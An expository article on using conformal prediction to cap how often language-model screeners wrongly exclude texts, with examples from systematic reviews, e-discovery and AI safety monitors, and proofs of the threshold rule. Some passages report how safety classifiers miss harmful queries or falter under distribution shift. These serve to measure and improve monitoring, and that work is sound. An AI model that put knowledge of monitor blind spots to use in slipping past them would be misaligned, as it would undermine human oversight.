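# Bounding the false-exclusion rate of language model screeners with distribution-free guarantees

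## Language model screeners and the error to be bounded

A language model screener uses a language model to sort texts into those to keep and those to discard. The screener includes the model, the prompt and the decision rule, since changing any of them changes which texts are kept. Screeners are useful when there is far more text than people can read. For the same reason, people rarely check the discarded texts, so a text discarded by mistake is usually never recovered.

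Conformal prediction and related risk-control methods are statistical procedures that cap how often a screener wrongly excludes a text. They use texts that people have already labelled to choose the screener's cut-off, and they provide a mathematical guarantee about the error rate on new texts. The guarantee holds even if the language model is inaccurate, as long as the labelled texts are representative of the new ones.

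### Three uses

In a systematic review, researchers try to collect every study that bears on a question. A database search returns thousands of records, most of them irrelevant, so reviewers read the titles and abstracts to decide which papers to fetch in full. *Evaluating human and LLM screening workflows in a conceptually complex scoping review* (Figalová, Huestegge and Böckler-Raettig, 2026) compared two human workflows with seven language model runs on 1,131 records. Two runs of OpenAI's GPT-5.4 kept fewer than half of the records and recovered 82 to 83% of the 316 studies that full-text reading confirmed as eligible. A lead reviewer working alone and a team of four trained assistants did about as well. Each of these workflows wrongly excluded roughly one eligible study in six. The two GPT-5.4 runs had the same set-up, but 29 eligible studies passed screening in only one of them.

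*Artificial intelligence-driven study selection in systematic reviews* reports better results. Across five medical reviews, Llama 3.1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash found 90 to 100% of the eligible studies from titles and abstracts and spared reviewers 62 to 97% of the reading.

Litigation poses a similar problem. Each side has to hand over the documents that meet the other side's requests, which lawyers call "responsive" documents. *Technology-Assisted Review in Electronic Discovery* (Grossman and Cormack, 2018) describes reading every document by hand as expensive and error-prone. *Comparing GenAI to Machine Learning and Manual Review for eDiscovery* (Cormack and Grossman, 2026) reanalyses a test in which the law firm Redgrave ran a generative AI tool from the company Relativity over 45,004 documents. An expert read a random sample of 1,000 and judged 73 responsive. The tool had picked out 64 of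 those 73 (87.7%). Because the sample contained so few responsive documents, the 95% confidence interval runs from 77.9 to 94.2%, so the tool may have missed anywhere from 6 to 22% of the responsive documents.

A safety monitor flags harmful prompts or outputs, so "excluding" a text means letting it pass unflagged. Anthropic's *Nuclear safeguards for AI* describes a monitor the company built with the US National Nuclear Security Administration to identify conversations about weapons development. On a few hundred synthetic test prompts, it caught 94.8% of the harmful ones. Monitors can also check a model's output as it appears. In *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026) had a second model rate the safety of the text so far and raised an alarm the first time the rating fell below a cut-off.

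### Counting the errors

A *positive* is a text that the screener should keep or flag, such as an eligible study, a responsive document or a harmful message. Every other text is a negative. The screener gives each text a *score*, which is higher when the text looks more like a positive, and excludes texts that score below the *threshold*. *Evaluate Classifier*, a help page for Reveal's document-review software, gives an example with a threshold of 70, where documents that score lower are treated as not relevant. Some tools are much less adjustable. Cormack and Grossman had only two usable cut-offs in Relativity's tool, one liberal and one strict, and "no principled way to choose between them".

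Suppose a screener processes 10,000 texts, of which 200 are positives and 9,800 are negatives. It excludes 10 of the positives and keeps 1,960 of the negatives.

| | Kept or flagged | Excluded | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positives | 190 | 10 | 200 |
| Negatives | 1,960 | 7,840 | 9,800 |
| Total | 2,150 | 7,850 | 10,000 |

Three error rates come out of this table, each with its own denominator:

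- The *false-exclusion rate* is the share of positives that the screener excludes: 10 / 200 = 5%. Other names for it are the false-negative rate and the miss rate. *Recall* is one minus this rate, so 95%.
- The *error among exclusions* is the share of excluded texts that are positives: 10 / 7,850 ≈ 0.13%. Statisticians call it the false omission rate, and lawyers call it elusion.
- The *false-alarm rate* is the share of negatives that the screener keeps or flags: 1,960 / 9,800 = 20%.

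The false-exclusion rate and the error among exclusions have the same numerator, the ten wrongly excluded texts, and are easy to confuse. The error among exclusions is only 0.13% in large part because positives are rare. If the screener excluded all 10,000 texts, it would lose every positive, but the error among exclusions would still be only 2%.

Lawyers often measure elusion anyway, because they can estimate it easily by reading a random sample of the discard pile. A January 2023 order, available on FindLaw, required Deal Genius to do this with documents that certain search queries from its opponent, O2COOL, had not hit. Converting elusion to recall is harder. *There is no one size fits all sample size*, from ACEDS, an association of e-discovery specialists, gives an example with 100,000 unreviewed documents. Reviewers sample 383 and find 5 responsive, which suggests that between 400 and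 3,000 responsive documents remain in the pile. The false-exclusion rate also depends on how many responsive documents the review had already found. Missing 3,000 would be a rate of 9% if the review had found 30,000, but 75% if it had found 1,000.

The false-alarm rate is calculated only from negatives, so it can be very low even for a screener that misses half the positives. *When Medical Safety Alignment Fails* (2026) reports that OpenAI's moderation tool blocked only 46% of harmful medical queries, with almost no false alarms. Llama Guard blocked more than 98%, but also blocked 6.4% of benign clinical queries. ShieldGemma matched that detection rate with 1.3% false alarms, so a classifier that separates harmful from benign queries well can catch nearly all the harmful ones with few false alarms.

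All of these rates are measured against human labels. In the Redgrave data, first-pass reviewers marked as non-responsive 34% of the documents that the expert considered responsive. In Figalová and colleagues' study, nobody read the full text of records that every workflow feeding the review had excluded, so any eligible studies among them are missing from the count of positives.

### Why accuracy is a poor guide

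Accuracy is the share of all texts that the screener classifies correctly. In the table above it is (190 + 7,840) / 10,000 = 80.3%. A screener that excluded everything would score 98%.

This happens with real models. *LLM4SCREENLIT* (Madeyski, Kitchenham and Shepperd, 2026) cites a biomedical review in which the small model gemma:7b found none of the 172 relevant studies but had an accuracy of 96.2%. It also reanalyses a much larger dataset from *SESR-Eval* (Huotala, Kuutila and Mäntylä, 2025), in which nine language models screened 34,528 papers from 24 software-engineering reviews. The largest review it examines in detail has 9,695 articles, 515 of them relevant. In the table below, the accuracy and false-exclusion figures for the four models come from *LLM4SCREENLIT*. The other columns and the last row follow from its counts.

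| Screener | Accuracy | False-exclusion rate | Error among exclusions | False-alarm rate | Share of articles excluded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 94.4% | 63.3% | 3.5% | 2.3% | 95.9% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 94.3% | 43.9% | 2.5% | 3.6% | 93.6% |
| GPT-4o | 81.7% | 5.8% | 0.4% | 19.0% | 77.0% |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 21.5% | 1.9% | 0.6% | 82.8% | 16.4% |
| Excluding everything | 94.7% | 100% | 5.3% | 0% | 100% |

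The most accurate model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, excluded 326 of the 515 relevant articles, while GPT-4o excluded 30. Excluding every article unread would have been even more accurate than using Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The error rate among excluded articles is also misleading. It is lower for GPT-4o than for GPT-4.1 nano, although GPT-4o excluded three times as many relevant articles, because GPT-4o excluded many more articles overall.

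These models are old, and current ones may well do better on the same articles. But any screener can be accurate overall and still lose many relevant articles, and the share it can lose at a given accuracy grows as relevant articles get rarer. In another of the 24 reviews, with 45 relevant articles among 3,703, GPT-4.1 mini reached 97.5% accuracy while losing 80% of the relevant ones.

A screener's accuracy also depends on the mix of texts it screens. Anthropic reports that its nuclear classifier had a detection rate of 94.8%, no false alarms and an accuracy of 96.2%. These figures are consistent only if nearly three-quarters of the test prompts were harmful. If one conversation in 1,000 were harmful, the same detection and false-alarm rates would give an accuracy above 99.99%, and a classifier that never flagged anything would reach 99.9%.

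### What a guarantee rests on

All of these figures are for screeners whose settings were already fixed. A user would rather start by choosing the largest acceptable false-exclusion rate, the *target rate* α, and then get a threshold that keeps the rate at or below α.

Bounding the false-exclusion rate requires a *calibration set*, meaning labelled texts that nobody used to train the model or write the prompt. A review team might label 1,500 randomly chosen records, try out prompts on 500 of them and set the other 1,000 aside for calibration. Testing the final prompt on the first 500 would make it look too good, because the team had reworded it until it worked on those records. Litigators have long had an equivalent, the "control set", which Grossman and Cormack define as a random sample independent of the training documents. The team can measure false exclusions only on the positives in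 the calibration set. If 2% of records are positives, 1,000 records yield about 20.

A *finite-sample* guarantee holds at any sample size, whereas many textbook formulas are accurate only for large samples. If a screener misses none of 20 calibration positives, the standard large-sample formula gives a miss rate of zero with a margin of error of zero. But a screener that really misses 10% of positives would miss none of 20 about one time in eight.

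*Distribution-free* means that the guarantee makes no assumption about the shape of the score distribution. A screener might score most positives near 0.9 and a few near 0.1. A bell curve fitted to those scores would misplace the low tail, where the false exclusions are. Conformal methods can work from the order of the scores alone, so an unusual distribution does not invalidate the guarantee.

That leaves one real assumption, *exchangeability*, which means that reordering the examples does not change their joint distribution. If 19 calibration positives and one new positive are exchangeable and no scores tie, the new one is equally likely to hold any of the 20 ranks by score. It therefore has a 1 in 20 chance of scoring lowest, whatever the scores mean. Conformal methods use this kind of counting to set their thresholds.

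Exchangeability is a weaker condition than independence. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2022) states its main theorem for independent draws from a single distribution. Such draws are exchangeable, but so are cards dealt from a shuffled deck, even though each card dealt changes what is left. Madeyski and colleagues advise against binomial confidence intervals in screening because the abstracts in a review are unlikely to be independent and identically distributed. This concern is reasonable when the labels come from, say, the first few hundred search results. But if the team shuffles the whole pool and labels a random part of it, the labelled and unlabelled records are exchangeable, no matter how the abstracts are related.

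A safety monitor's calibration set can't include a random sample of future messages, because users haven't written them yet. Exchangeability is therefore an assumption that future traffic will be like the calibration set, and any shift between the two can break the guarantee. Anthropic saw such a shift after testing its classifier on synthetic prompts, when events in the Middle East led to a run of news-related conversations and the classifier wrongly flagged some of them.

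The assumption is about the texts, not the model's quality. That is convenient because many screeners use a language model's confidence as their score, and *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (2026) notes that this confidence often doesn't match how often the model is right. Can a bound on the false-exclusion rate hold when the model's confidence is unreliable?

Angelopoulos and Bates show that conformal guarantees hold for any score, even random noise, but the quality of the score affects how many texts the screener can discard. Calibration picks a cut-off without changing the order of the texts, as *ConformalGuard* (2026) notes for phishing detectors. A random score mixes positives and negatives evenly, so a cut-off that excludes 5% of the positives excludes about 5% of all texts, or about 500 out of 10,000. The screener in the table of counts discarded 7,850 at the same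 false-exclusion rate.

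## Verbal confidence as a score

There are several ways to get a score out of a language model, and they differ in how well they rank texts.

### Four ways to get a score

The simplest way to get a score from a language model is to ask for one. *TiAb Review Plugin* (2026) describes a browser tool for systematic reviews that asks a model for the probability, from 0 to 1, that a study belongs in the review, along with reasons and supporting passages from the abstract. Researchers call a number stated this way *verbal confidence*.

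Before a model outputs a token (a word or part of a word), it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. If the prompt asks for a one-word "yes" or "no", the *token probability* of "yes" can serve as the score. Interfaces that expose these probabilities usually give their logarithms, called log-probabilities.

Users can also run the same prompt several times and use the share of "keep" answers as the score. Ten runs allow only 11 different scores and cost ten times as much as one run.

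Users with enough labelled examples can also train a classifier. Its input can be the text itself or the language model's internal activations. *Auxiliary uncertainty signals for LLM-assisted systematic review screening* (2026) takes the first approach, using a purpose-built classifier to give the language model an estimate of uncertainty. In *Process Supervision of Confidence Margin for Calibrated LLM Reasoning*, Wang, Zuo and colleagues (2026) trained a small two-layer network on activations from maths problems. The network's scores covered a much wider range than the verbal confidence of a comparison model. The training examples must be separate from the calibration set.

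Verbal confidence can mean either the model's stated probability that a text is relevant or its confidence in its own decision to include or exclude the text. In the second case, if a model answers "exclude" with confidence 0.95, the relevance score should be 0.05. Thresholding the raw 0.95 would rank the most confident exclusions alongside the most confident inclusions.

It also matters whether the prompt asks for confidence before or after the model answers. *Beyond Calibration* (2026) compared the two. On maths problems, Claude Sonnet 4.6's confidence was no better than chance at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones when stated before the answer, but much better than chance when stated afterwards.

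### What current interfaces expose

Log-probabilities are becoming less available from commercial models. *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Hsiao, 2026) lists what each company's models return. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 gave the probabilities of up to 20 candidate tokens at each position. GPT-5 gave none, and GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 give five, but only in some configurations. Google withdrew the feature with Gemini 3.0 Pro, and Anthropic has never offered it for Claude.

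The newest models also seem to restrict access to log-probabilities. In *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models*, a thread on Google's developer forum, a user reports getting none from Gemini 3.6 Flash. On OpenAI's forum, *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?* quotes an error message stating that "logprobs are not supported with reasoning models". Another thread there, *GPT-5.1/5.2*, describes getting them with reasoning effort set to "none", but losing them when requesting output in a fixed format. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page lists no "none" setting, and the vendor EvoLink reports that the model rejects requests for log-probabilities. OpenAI offers "none" on the smaller GPT-6.1 Terra, so log-probabilities may still be available there.

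Verbal confidence and repeated answers work with any model, though companies now restrict the settings for these too. *Temperature* controls how random a model's output is, and researchers often set it to 0 to get nearly the same answer every time. Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility* page says that Claude 4.7 and later models reject any temperature below 1. A verbal score from one of these models is therefore random and may change if the model is asked again. The bound still holds if the calibration texts and the new texts go through the same procedure.

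Open-weight models, which users can run on their own machines, expose all their internals, including token probabilities, but this access may be less useful than it sounds. Ashby, Nguyen and Luo reviewed 106 studies of conformal methods for language models in *Uncertainty-Aware Large Language Models*. They expected scores based on token probabilities to do best, but methods that didn't use token probabilities tended to come closer to their target error rates. The studies used different tasks and datasets, so the type of score may not explain the difference.

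### Calibration and ranking

A score is *calibrated* if it matches observed frequencies: of the texts given 0.8, 80% are positives. In symbols, Pr(positive | score = s) = s for every value s. This has nothing to do with the calibration set, despite the name. Two measures are common:

- *Expected calibration error* (ECE) sorts the texts into bins by score, takes the gap between the average score and the share of positives in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its size.
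- The *Brier score* is the average squared difference between the score and the truth, with 1 for a positive and 0 for a negative. It also depends partly on ranking.

A score *ranks* well if positives score above negatives. The usual measure is the *AUROC*, the probability that a randomly chosen positive scores higher than a randomly chosen negative, counting a tie as half. A random score gets 0.5 and a perfect ranking gets 1.

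A score can be well calibrated and still fail to separate positives from negatives, or the reverse. Suppose 200 of 10,000 texts are positive. A model that gives every text a score of 0.02 is perfectly calibrated, since 2% of the texts are positive, but its scores can't tell any two texts apart. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) makes the same point about a model whose confidence always equals its overall accuracy. A model that gives every positive 0.99 and every negative 0.97 is badly calibrated, but a threshold of 0.98 separates the two groups perfectly.

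A threshold can be valid without either property, but it is useful only if the scores tend to rank positives above negatives, because the screener can only discard negatives that score below nearly all the positives.

Even a high AUROC doesn't guarantee this, because it averages over all the positives, while a strict target depends on the few that score lowest. Two screeners could both have an AUROC of 0.95. In one, every positive outscores 95% of the negatives. In the other, 95% of the positives outscore every negative, but the remaining 5% score below all of them. At a target false-exclusion rate of 1%, the first screener can discard 95% of the negatives and the second can't discard any.

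### How well stated confidence ranks answers

Most research on verbal confidence uses quiz questions and checks whether a model is more confident when it is right. This matters for screening because models wrongly exclude some positives. Lowering the threshold can recover those positives without also including many negatives only if the model was less confident in the wrong exclusions than in the correct ones.

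Verbal confidence works badly as a score for small models. Cacioli (2026), in *Verbal Confidence Saturation in 3–9B Open-Weight Instruction-Tuned LLMs*, asked seven open-weight models with 3 to 9 billion parameters 524 trivia questions and had them state their confidence from 0 to 100. On average, 91.7% of the answers came with a confidence of 95 or more, and AUROC ranged from 0.527 to 0.683. When ten verbal categories replaced the numbers, accuracy fell below 5% for five of the seven models. The prompts were minimal, so better ones might have given better results.

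Larger models also give mostly high confidence scores, but their scores are more informative. Cacioli (2026), in *Screen Before You Interpret*, analysed 33 models on up to 1,500 multiple-choice questions each, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The median model gave a confidence of 90 or more on 91% of the questions. AUROC averaged 0.697 and ranged from 0.498, for a tiny model that nearly always stated 100, to 0.806. For most of the models, a cut-off of 50 was useless because almost every wrong answer scored above it. With a cut-off of 90 or 95, confidence separated right from wrong answers better than chance in 28 or 29 of the 33 models. The midpoint can therefore be a poor threshold even when the ranking is decent, which is a good reason to set the threshold from labelled data.

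The same analysis discarded 980 of the 1,500 confidence values for one model, GPT-oss-120B, because the software had filled in 50 whenever it couldn't find a number in the output. In a screener, the safe choice is to keep any text without a usable score.

Hsiao's experiments are closer to screening, because the models judged whether a text met a criterion. Ten models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google checked 2,700 pieces of text for factual faithfulness, answering true or false with a confidence from 0 to 100. Hsiao then added to the prompt a warning that the model had been overconfident in the past and an instruction to argue both sides before deciding. Calibration error fell for all ten models, from 9.1% to 3.3% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the scores spread more evenly over the scale. With these additions, the older models lost some accuracy, but the newer ones became slightly more accurate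 on average. The wider spread matters more than the lower error for setting a threshold, because it gives the user more places to put the cut-off.

Hsiao also compared verbal confidence with token probabilities on four GPT models, using expert ratings of summaries. Agreement between verbal confidence and the experts' ranking improved steadily from GPT-4o to GPT-5.4, while agreement for the token-probability method went up and down. The old advice to prefer token probabilities may therefore be out of date, at least for GPT models.

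Agreement among repeated answers may rank cases better than verbal confidence does. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026) compared these two signals and a third taken from the model's internal activations. The calibration errors were 0.036 for verbal confidence, 0.043 for agreement and 0.037 for the activation signal, too close to tell apart. But agreement had more than twice the *resolution* of verbal confidence, meaning it was much better at separating cases with different chances of being right. The questions weren't identical for each signal, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

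There is less evidence on models from the second half of 2026, and some of it is indirect. *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026) found that most of the models available in June were overconfident, by up to 29 percentage points, while GPT-5.6 Sol, tested in July, was almost exactly calibrated. The largest gap between a model's average confidence on right and wrong answers also grew, from 7.8 points among the June models to 12.4 among the July ones. Text screening may have improved in the same way, but a test on portraits can't establish that.

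### Confidence in abstract screening

*LLM-Assisted Abstract Screening with OLIVER* (Godhwani and Benrimoh, 2025) tested verbal confidence on two real reviews, one with 821 abstracts, of which 63 were finally included, and one with 7,741, of which 71 were. The paper's open-source tool, OLIVER, gives a model the inclusion criteria as a checklist and asks for a decision and a confidence between 0 and 1. The table shows results against the studies finally included, using the original criteria. The last row combines two models, keeping an abstract if either one did and averaging their confidence.

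| Screener | Recall, review 1 | AUROC, review 1 | Recall, review 2 | AUROC, review 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 90.5% | 0.80 | 52.1% | 0.70 |
| GPT-5 mini | 100% | 0.76 | 80.3% | 0.72 |
| GPT-5 nano | 98.4% | 0.75 | 14.1% | 0.69 |
| GPT-4o mini | 71.4% | 0.55 | 46.5% | 0.66 |
| Claude Sonnet | 52.4% | 0.68 | not tested | not tested |
| Claude Haiku | 85.7% | 0.61 | 33.8% | 0.56 |
| Gemini Flash | 98.4% | 0.75 | 21.1% | 0.53 |
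| Grok 4 Fast | 92.1% | 0.76 | 43.7% | 0.70 |
| Grok 4 Fast with GPT-5 nano | 100% | 0.91 | 43.7% | 0.84 |

The same model could perform very differently on the two reviews. GPT-5 nano found 62 of the 63 studies in the first review but only 10 of the 71 in the second, so a user can't assume that a threshold that worked on one review will work on the next.

Averaging two models' confidence improved the ranking in both reviews. In the second, AUROC rose from 0.70 to 0.84, but recall was the same as with Grok 4 Fast alone. A lower threshold on the averaged score might therefore recover studies that both models had wrongly excluded. The second model saw the first one's decision and confidence, so the two scores weren't independent.

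The AUROC figures probably understate how well these models could rank abstracts. In the first review, GPT-5 mini's keep-or-exclude decisions alone would give an AUROC of 0.89, which is the average of its recall and the share of negatives it excluded. The reported value is 0.76, which suggests that Godhwani and Benrimoh used the confidence number without reversing it for exclusions.

They conclude that calibration was poor for single models and much better for pairs, but the calibration figures are hard to interpret. In the first review, GPT-5's ECE was 0.08 when the positives were the 191 abstracts that people sent on to full-text reading, and 0.40 when they were the 63 finally included. That is a difference of 0.32, but relabelling 128 of 821 abstracts can change the ECE by at most 0.16 if the scores and bins stay the same.

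Reviewers already set thresholds on scores like these, often by eye. *Towards LLM Accelerated Rapid Reviews for Software Tool Discovery* (2026) averaged the probabilities stated by two models for 3,233 papers, plotted them in order and put the cut-off at 0.90, where the curve began to drop. This kept 569 papers, with a respectable recall of 90.9% against human judgement. But the shape of the curve doesn't depend on where the relevant papers fall in the ranking, so the method can't guarantee any particular false-exclusion rate.

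### The cost of tied scores

Models tend to reuse a few round numbers. *Understanding LLMs in Title-Abstract Screening* (2026) reports that models rarely output 0.5, while 0.3 and 0.7 are fairly common. When many texts share a score, any threshold keeps or excludes all of them.

Suppose a model gives 10,000 texts these scores:

| Score | Positives | Negatives |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | 4 | 3,000 |
| 0.1 | 12 | 5,500 |
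| 0.2 or more | 184 | 1,300 |

A target rate of 5% allows the screener to lose 10 of the 200 positives. Excluding only the texts that score 0.0 discards 3,004 texts and loses 4 positives. Excluding those that score 0.1 as well would discard 8,516 texts but lose 16 positives, which is 8%. No cut-off lies between these two, so the screener can discard only 3,004 texts.

*ConformalGuard* (October 2026) measured this drawback on phishing detection. It bounds the false-alarm rate, which is the share of legitimate emails that the detector flags, rather than the false-exclusion rate in the example. The method is the same, except that it calibrates on legitimate emails instead of positives.

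Three detectors scored 39,935 public emails, in which the harmful class was about 29% phishing and 71% ordinary spam. One was BERT, a small language model from 2018 that the researchers trained on 26,202 of the emails. The others were Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o, which received only a prompt for the probability of phishing. BERT produced 1,176 different scores. Claude produced 11, with none between 0.3 and 0.7, and GPT-4o produced 10.

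The target was a false-alarm rate of 1%. The researchers tuned the conventional approach's threshold on a validation set of 3,742 emails and calibrated the conformal approach on a separate set of 2,000 legitimate emails. The conformal approach flags a new email only if at most 19 of those 2,000 scored as high or higher, since (19 + 1) / 2,001 is just under 1%. Counting equal scores keeps the bound valid when there are ties. The test set had 7,991 emails. Recall is the share of harmful emails flagged.

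| Detector | Different scores | False alarms, tuned threshold | Recall, tuned threshold | False alarms, conformal | Recall, conformal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 1,176 | 0.8% | 99.6% | 0.6% | 99.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 11 | 4.0% | 93.8% | 0.8% | 87.5% |
| GPT-4o | 10 | 1.5% | 88.7% | 0.1% | 56.4% |

The choice of method hardly mattered with BERT, but with Claude the tuned threshold produced four times as many false alarms as intended. Chance is unlikely to explain this, because the validation set had 1,705 legitimate emails, easily enough to distinguish a false-alarm rate of 4% from one of 1%. More likely, the threshold fell on a score that many emails shared, and all of them were flagged. If so, handling ties carefully would have removed much of the excess even without a conformal method, although it wouldn't have provided a guarantee.

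GPT-4o's tuned threshold gave 1.5% false alarms, just over the 1% target, and the next stricter cut-off gave 0.1%. The conformal method had to use the stricter one to stay under the target, which lowered recall by 32 percentage points. Relaxing the target doesn't always help. Claude's results were identical at targets of 1% and 5%, because no other cut-off became available.

The researchers also tried two standard corrections to a model's probabilities before setting the threshold. *Temperature scaling* (unrelated to the temperature setting for sampling) converts each score s to log-odds, ln(s / (1 − s)), divides by a constant T and converts back to a probability. With T = 2, a score of 0.90 becomes 0.75 and 0.95 becomes 0.81. A cut-off between 0.75 and 0.81 then flags the same emails as one between 0.90 and 0.95 did before. *Isotonic regression* replaces the scores using a step function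 that never decreases. It can merge neighbouring scores, but it can't reorder them or split a tie. For Claude and GPT-4o, both methods produced the same decisions as the original scores, including the excess false alarms.

Running the model several times did help. The researchers scored the emails again with GPT-4o at a nonzero temperature, then compared a single run with the average of three:

| GPT-4o, conformal threshold | Different scores | False alarms | Recall |
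|---|---|---|---|
| One random run | 33 | 0.49% | 28.5% |
| Average of three random runs | 105 | 0.51% | 73.2% |

Averaging over runs can produce values between the scores the model usually gives. For example, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.8 average to 0.77. Averaging also reduces noise, which seems to matter at least as much, since the single random run had three times as many different scores as the deterministic one but only half its recall. Three runs cost three times as much as one, and the number of runs has to be fixed before calibration.

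Breaking ties at random uses fewer resources. It raised GPT-4o's recall to 80.0% with about 1.1% false alarms on the test set, a small excess that the researchers attribute to chance. But 17% of decisions then depended on a random number, so the same email could be flagged one time and passed the next. This is awkward for a reviewer or safety team that may have to explain a decision later.

Both prompted models are now out of date. Anthropic lists Claude Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 among its current models, and OpenAI recommends GPT-6.2 Astra for demanding work. Newer models may use more of the scale, which users can check by counting the different scores in their own calibration set. But the averaging result may have become more relevant. Recent Claude models no longer accept a temperature of 0, so a single score from one of them is more like GPT-4o's one random run than its deterministic scores.

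## Setting a threshold from the scores of known positives

The screener's scores rank the texts but don't include a cutoff. Conformal methods set the threshold near the bottom of the scores the screener gives to the calibration positives. They don't use the negatives in the calibration set.

### The basic rule

With n calibration positives and a target rate α, the procedure has three steps:

1. Score the positives with the final screener and sort the scores from lowest to highest: s₁ ≤ s₂ ≤ … ≤ sₙ.
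2. Calculate k = ⌊α(n + 1)⌋, where the brackets mean rounding down to a whole number.
3. Exclude every new text that scores strictly below sₖ and keep the rest. If k is 0, keep everything.

Suppose there are 100 calibration positives and the target is 5%. Then α(n + 1) = 0.05 × 101 = 5.05, so k = 5. If the five lowest scores are 0.04, 0.11, 0.15, 0.22 and 0.31, the threshold is the fifth, 0.31, and four calibration positives fall below it.

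A threshold of 0.33 would be too high. It would exclude five of the 100 known positives, which is exactly 5%, but a new positive would have a 6 in 101 chance (5.9%) of scoring below it.

Vovk (2012), in *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors*, gave this rule for a spam filter, to limit false alarms on genuine email. *ConformalGuard* limits the same kind of error in phishing detectors. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *Extractable Memorization from First Principles*, use the same rule to test whether a language model has memorised a text. They take comparable texts that were not in the model's training data and rank them by how likely the model is to reproduce them. They claim memorisation only if the model is more likely to reproduce the tested text than the K-th text in that ranking. The spam filter and the memorisation test both count from the top of the ranking,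 because the more serious mistake in each comes from a score that is too high.

Vovk's experiments also show why calibration should be done separately for each class. He trained a classifier on 2,602 emails from a public collection, calibrated it on 999 and tested it on 1,000, with a target error rate of 5%. An error meant rejecting a message's true label. Calibrating on all the emails together gave an error rate of 3.64% on genuine email and 9.06% on spam, averaged over eight runs. Calibrating on each class separately gave 5.10% and 5.15%, respectively.

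### Why the rule works

The proof is a counting argument. We assume that the n calibration positives and one new positive are n + 1 exchangeable texts and, for now, that no two scores are equal.

The rule excludes the new positive if it scores below sₖ, which happens exactly when it has one of the k lowest scores among all n + 1 texts. If it scores below sₖ, at most k − 1 calibration positives score lower than it does, so it is among the lowest k. Conversely, if it is among the lowest k, at most k − 1 calibration positives score lower than it does, so sₖ is above its score.

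Exchangeability makes every rank from 1 to n + 1 equally likely, so

Pr(the rule excludes a new positive) = k / (n + 1) ≤ α.

With 100 calibration positives and k = 5, the probability is 5/101, or 4.95%.

In practice the user labels a random set of texts and doesn't know in advance how many positives it will contain. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024) prove in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* that this doesn't matter, because if all the texts are exchangeable, the positives among them are too, however many there are.

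Rounding k down makes the rule slightly more cautious than the target requires. *Reliable Statistical Guarantees for Conformal Predictors with Small Datasets* (2025) derives the gap between the target and the average false-exclusion rate, which is always less than 1/(n + 1). That is tiny for 1,000 positives but noticeable for a few dozen. At a 5% target, k is 1 for any n from 19 to 38. The average false-exclusion rate is 1/20, or 5%, with 19 positives and 1/39, or 2.6%, with 38. Finding a 39th positive helps a lot, because it raises k to 2 and allows a less cautious threshold.

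### Tied scores

Language models often give many texts the same score, so the proof has to cover ties. One of the n + 1 texts is "low" if at most k of the n + 1 scores, including its own, are at or below its score. The rule excludes the new positive exactly when that positive is low.

At most k texts can be low, because no low text scores above the highest-scoring low text, and at most k texts score at or below that one. Under exchangeability, the new positive is as likely to be low as any other text, so its probability of being low is at most k/(n + 1). Ties can reduce this probability but can't raise it.

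The guarantee depends on excluding only texts that score *strictly* below the threshold. Suppose the threshold is the fifth-lowest score among 100 calibration positives, of which 3 score 0.0 and another 10 score 0.1. The threshold is then 0.1, and excluding only texts that score below it loses about 3% of positives. Excluding texts that score exactly 0.1 as well would lose about 13%.

### The same threshold from conformal risk control

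Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, generalise the rule to other kinds of error. Their method needs a *loss*, which is a number measuring how bad the outcome is for one example. For a screener with threshold t, the loss on a positive is 1 if the positive scores below t and 0 otherwise. Let R(t) be the average loss over the n calibration positives, which is the share of them that the screener would exclude. The method chooses the largest t for which

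(n / (n + 1)) × R(t) + 1 / (n + 1) ≤ α.

The added 1/(n + 1) treats the new positive as if the screener had already missed it. Multiplying both sides by n + 1 gives

(number of calibration positives below t) + 1 ≤ α(n + 1).

The left side is a whole number, so the condition allows at most k − 1 calibration positives below t. The largest t that satisfies it is sₖ, the threshold from the basic rule.

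The general proof uses the same idea. If the user knew all n + 1 losses, they could choose the highest threshold that keeps their average at or below α. Exchangeability would then make the expected loss on the new example equal to that average. Since the new loss is unknown, the method assumes the worst possible value, which can only lower the threshold.

This version has the advantage of allowing partial losses. In one of the paper's experiments, the loss was the share of a gut polyp's pixels that an image model missed. With 1,000 calibration images and a target of 10%, the average loss over 1,000 random splits of the data was 9.87%. The method requires that the loss never fall as the threshold rises; the paper proves that otherwise the expected loss can come arbitrarily close to the worst possible value.

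Partial losses also change what the guarantee covers. If each example is a whole review and the loss is the share of eligible studies missed, a review with 5 eligible studies counts as much as one with 500.

*CARE* (Bedi, Lin and colleagues, 2026) applies the method with a 0/1 loss to medical summaries written by a language model. Its tool flags sentences that the source document doesn't support, and the loss is 1 if the tool misses any unsupported sentence in a document. The target failure rate was 15%, and the average rates on five datasets ranged from 5.7% to 12.8%. Ties probably explain some of the gap, because each sentence's score is the average of five ratings of 0, 0.5 or 1 and can take only 11 values.

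### How much the rate varies between calibration sets

The probability k/(n + 1) is an *average guarantee* because it averages over the random draw of both the calibration set and the new positive. But a user normally draws one calibration set, sets the threshold and applies it to everything that follows. Angelopoulos and Bates point out that a fresh calibration set would give a different error rate, even if the user could measure both rates perfectly.

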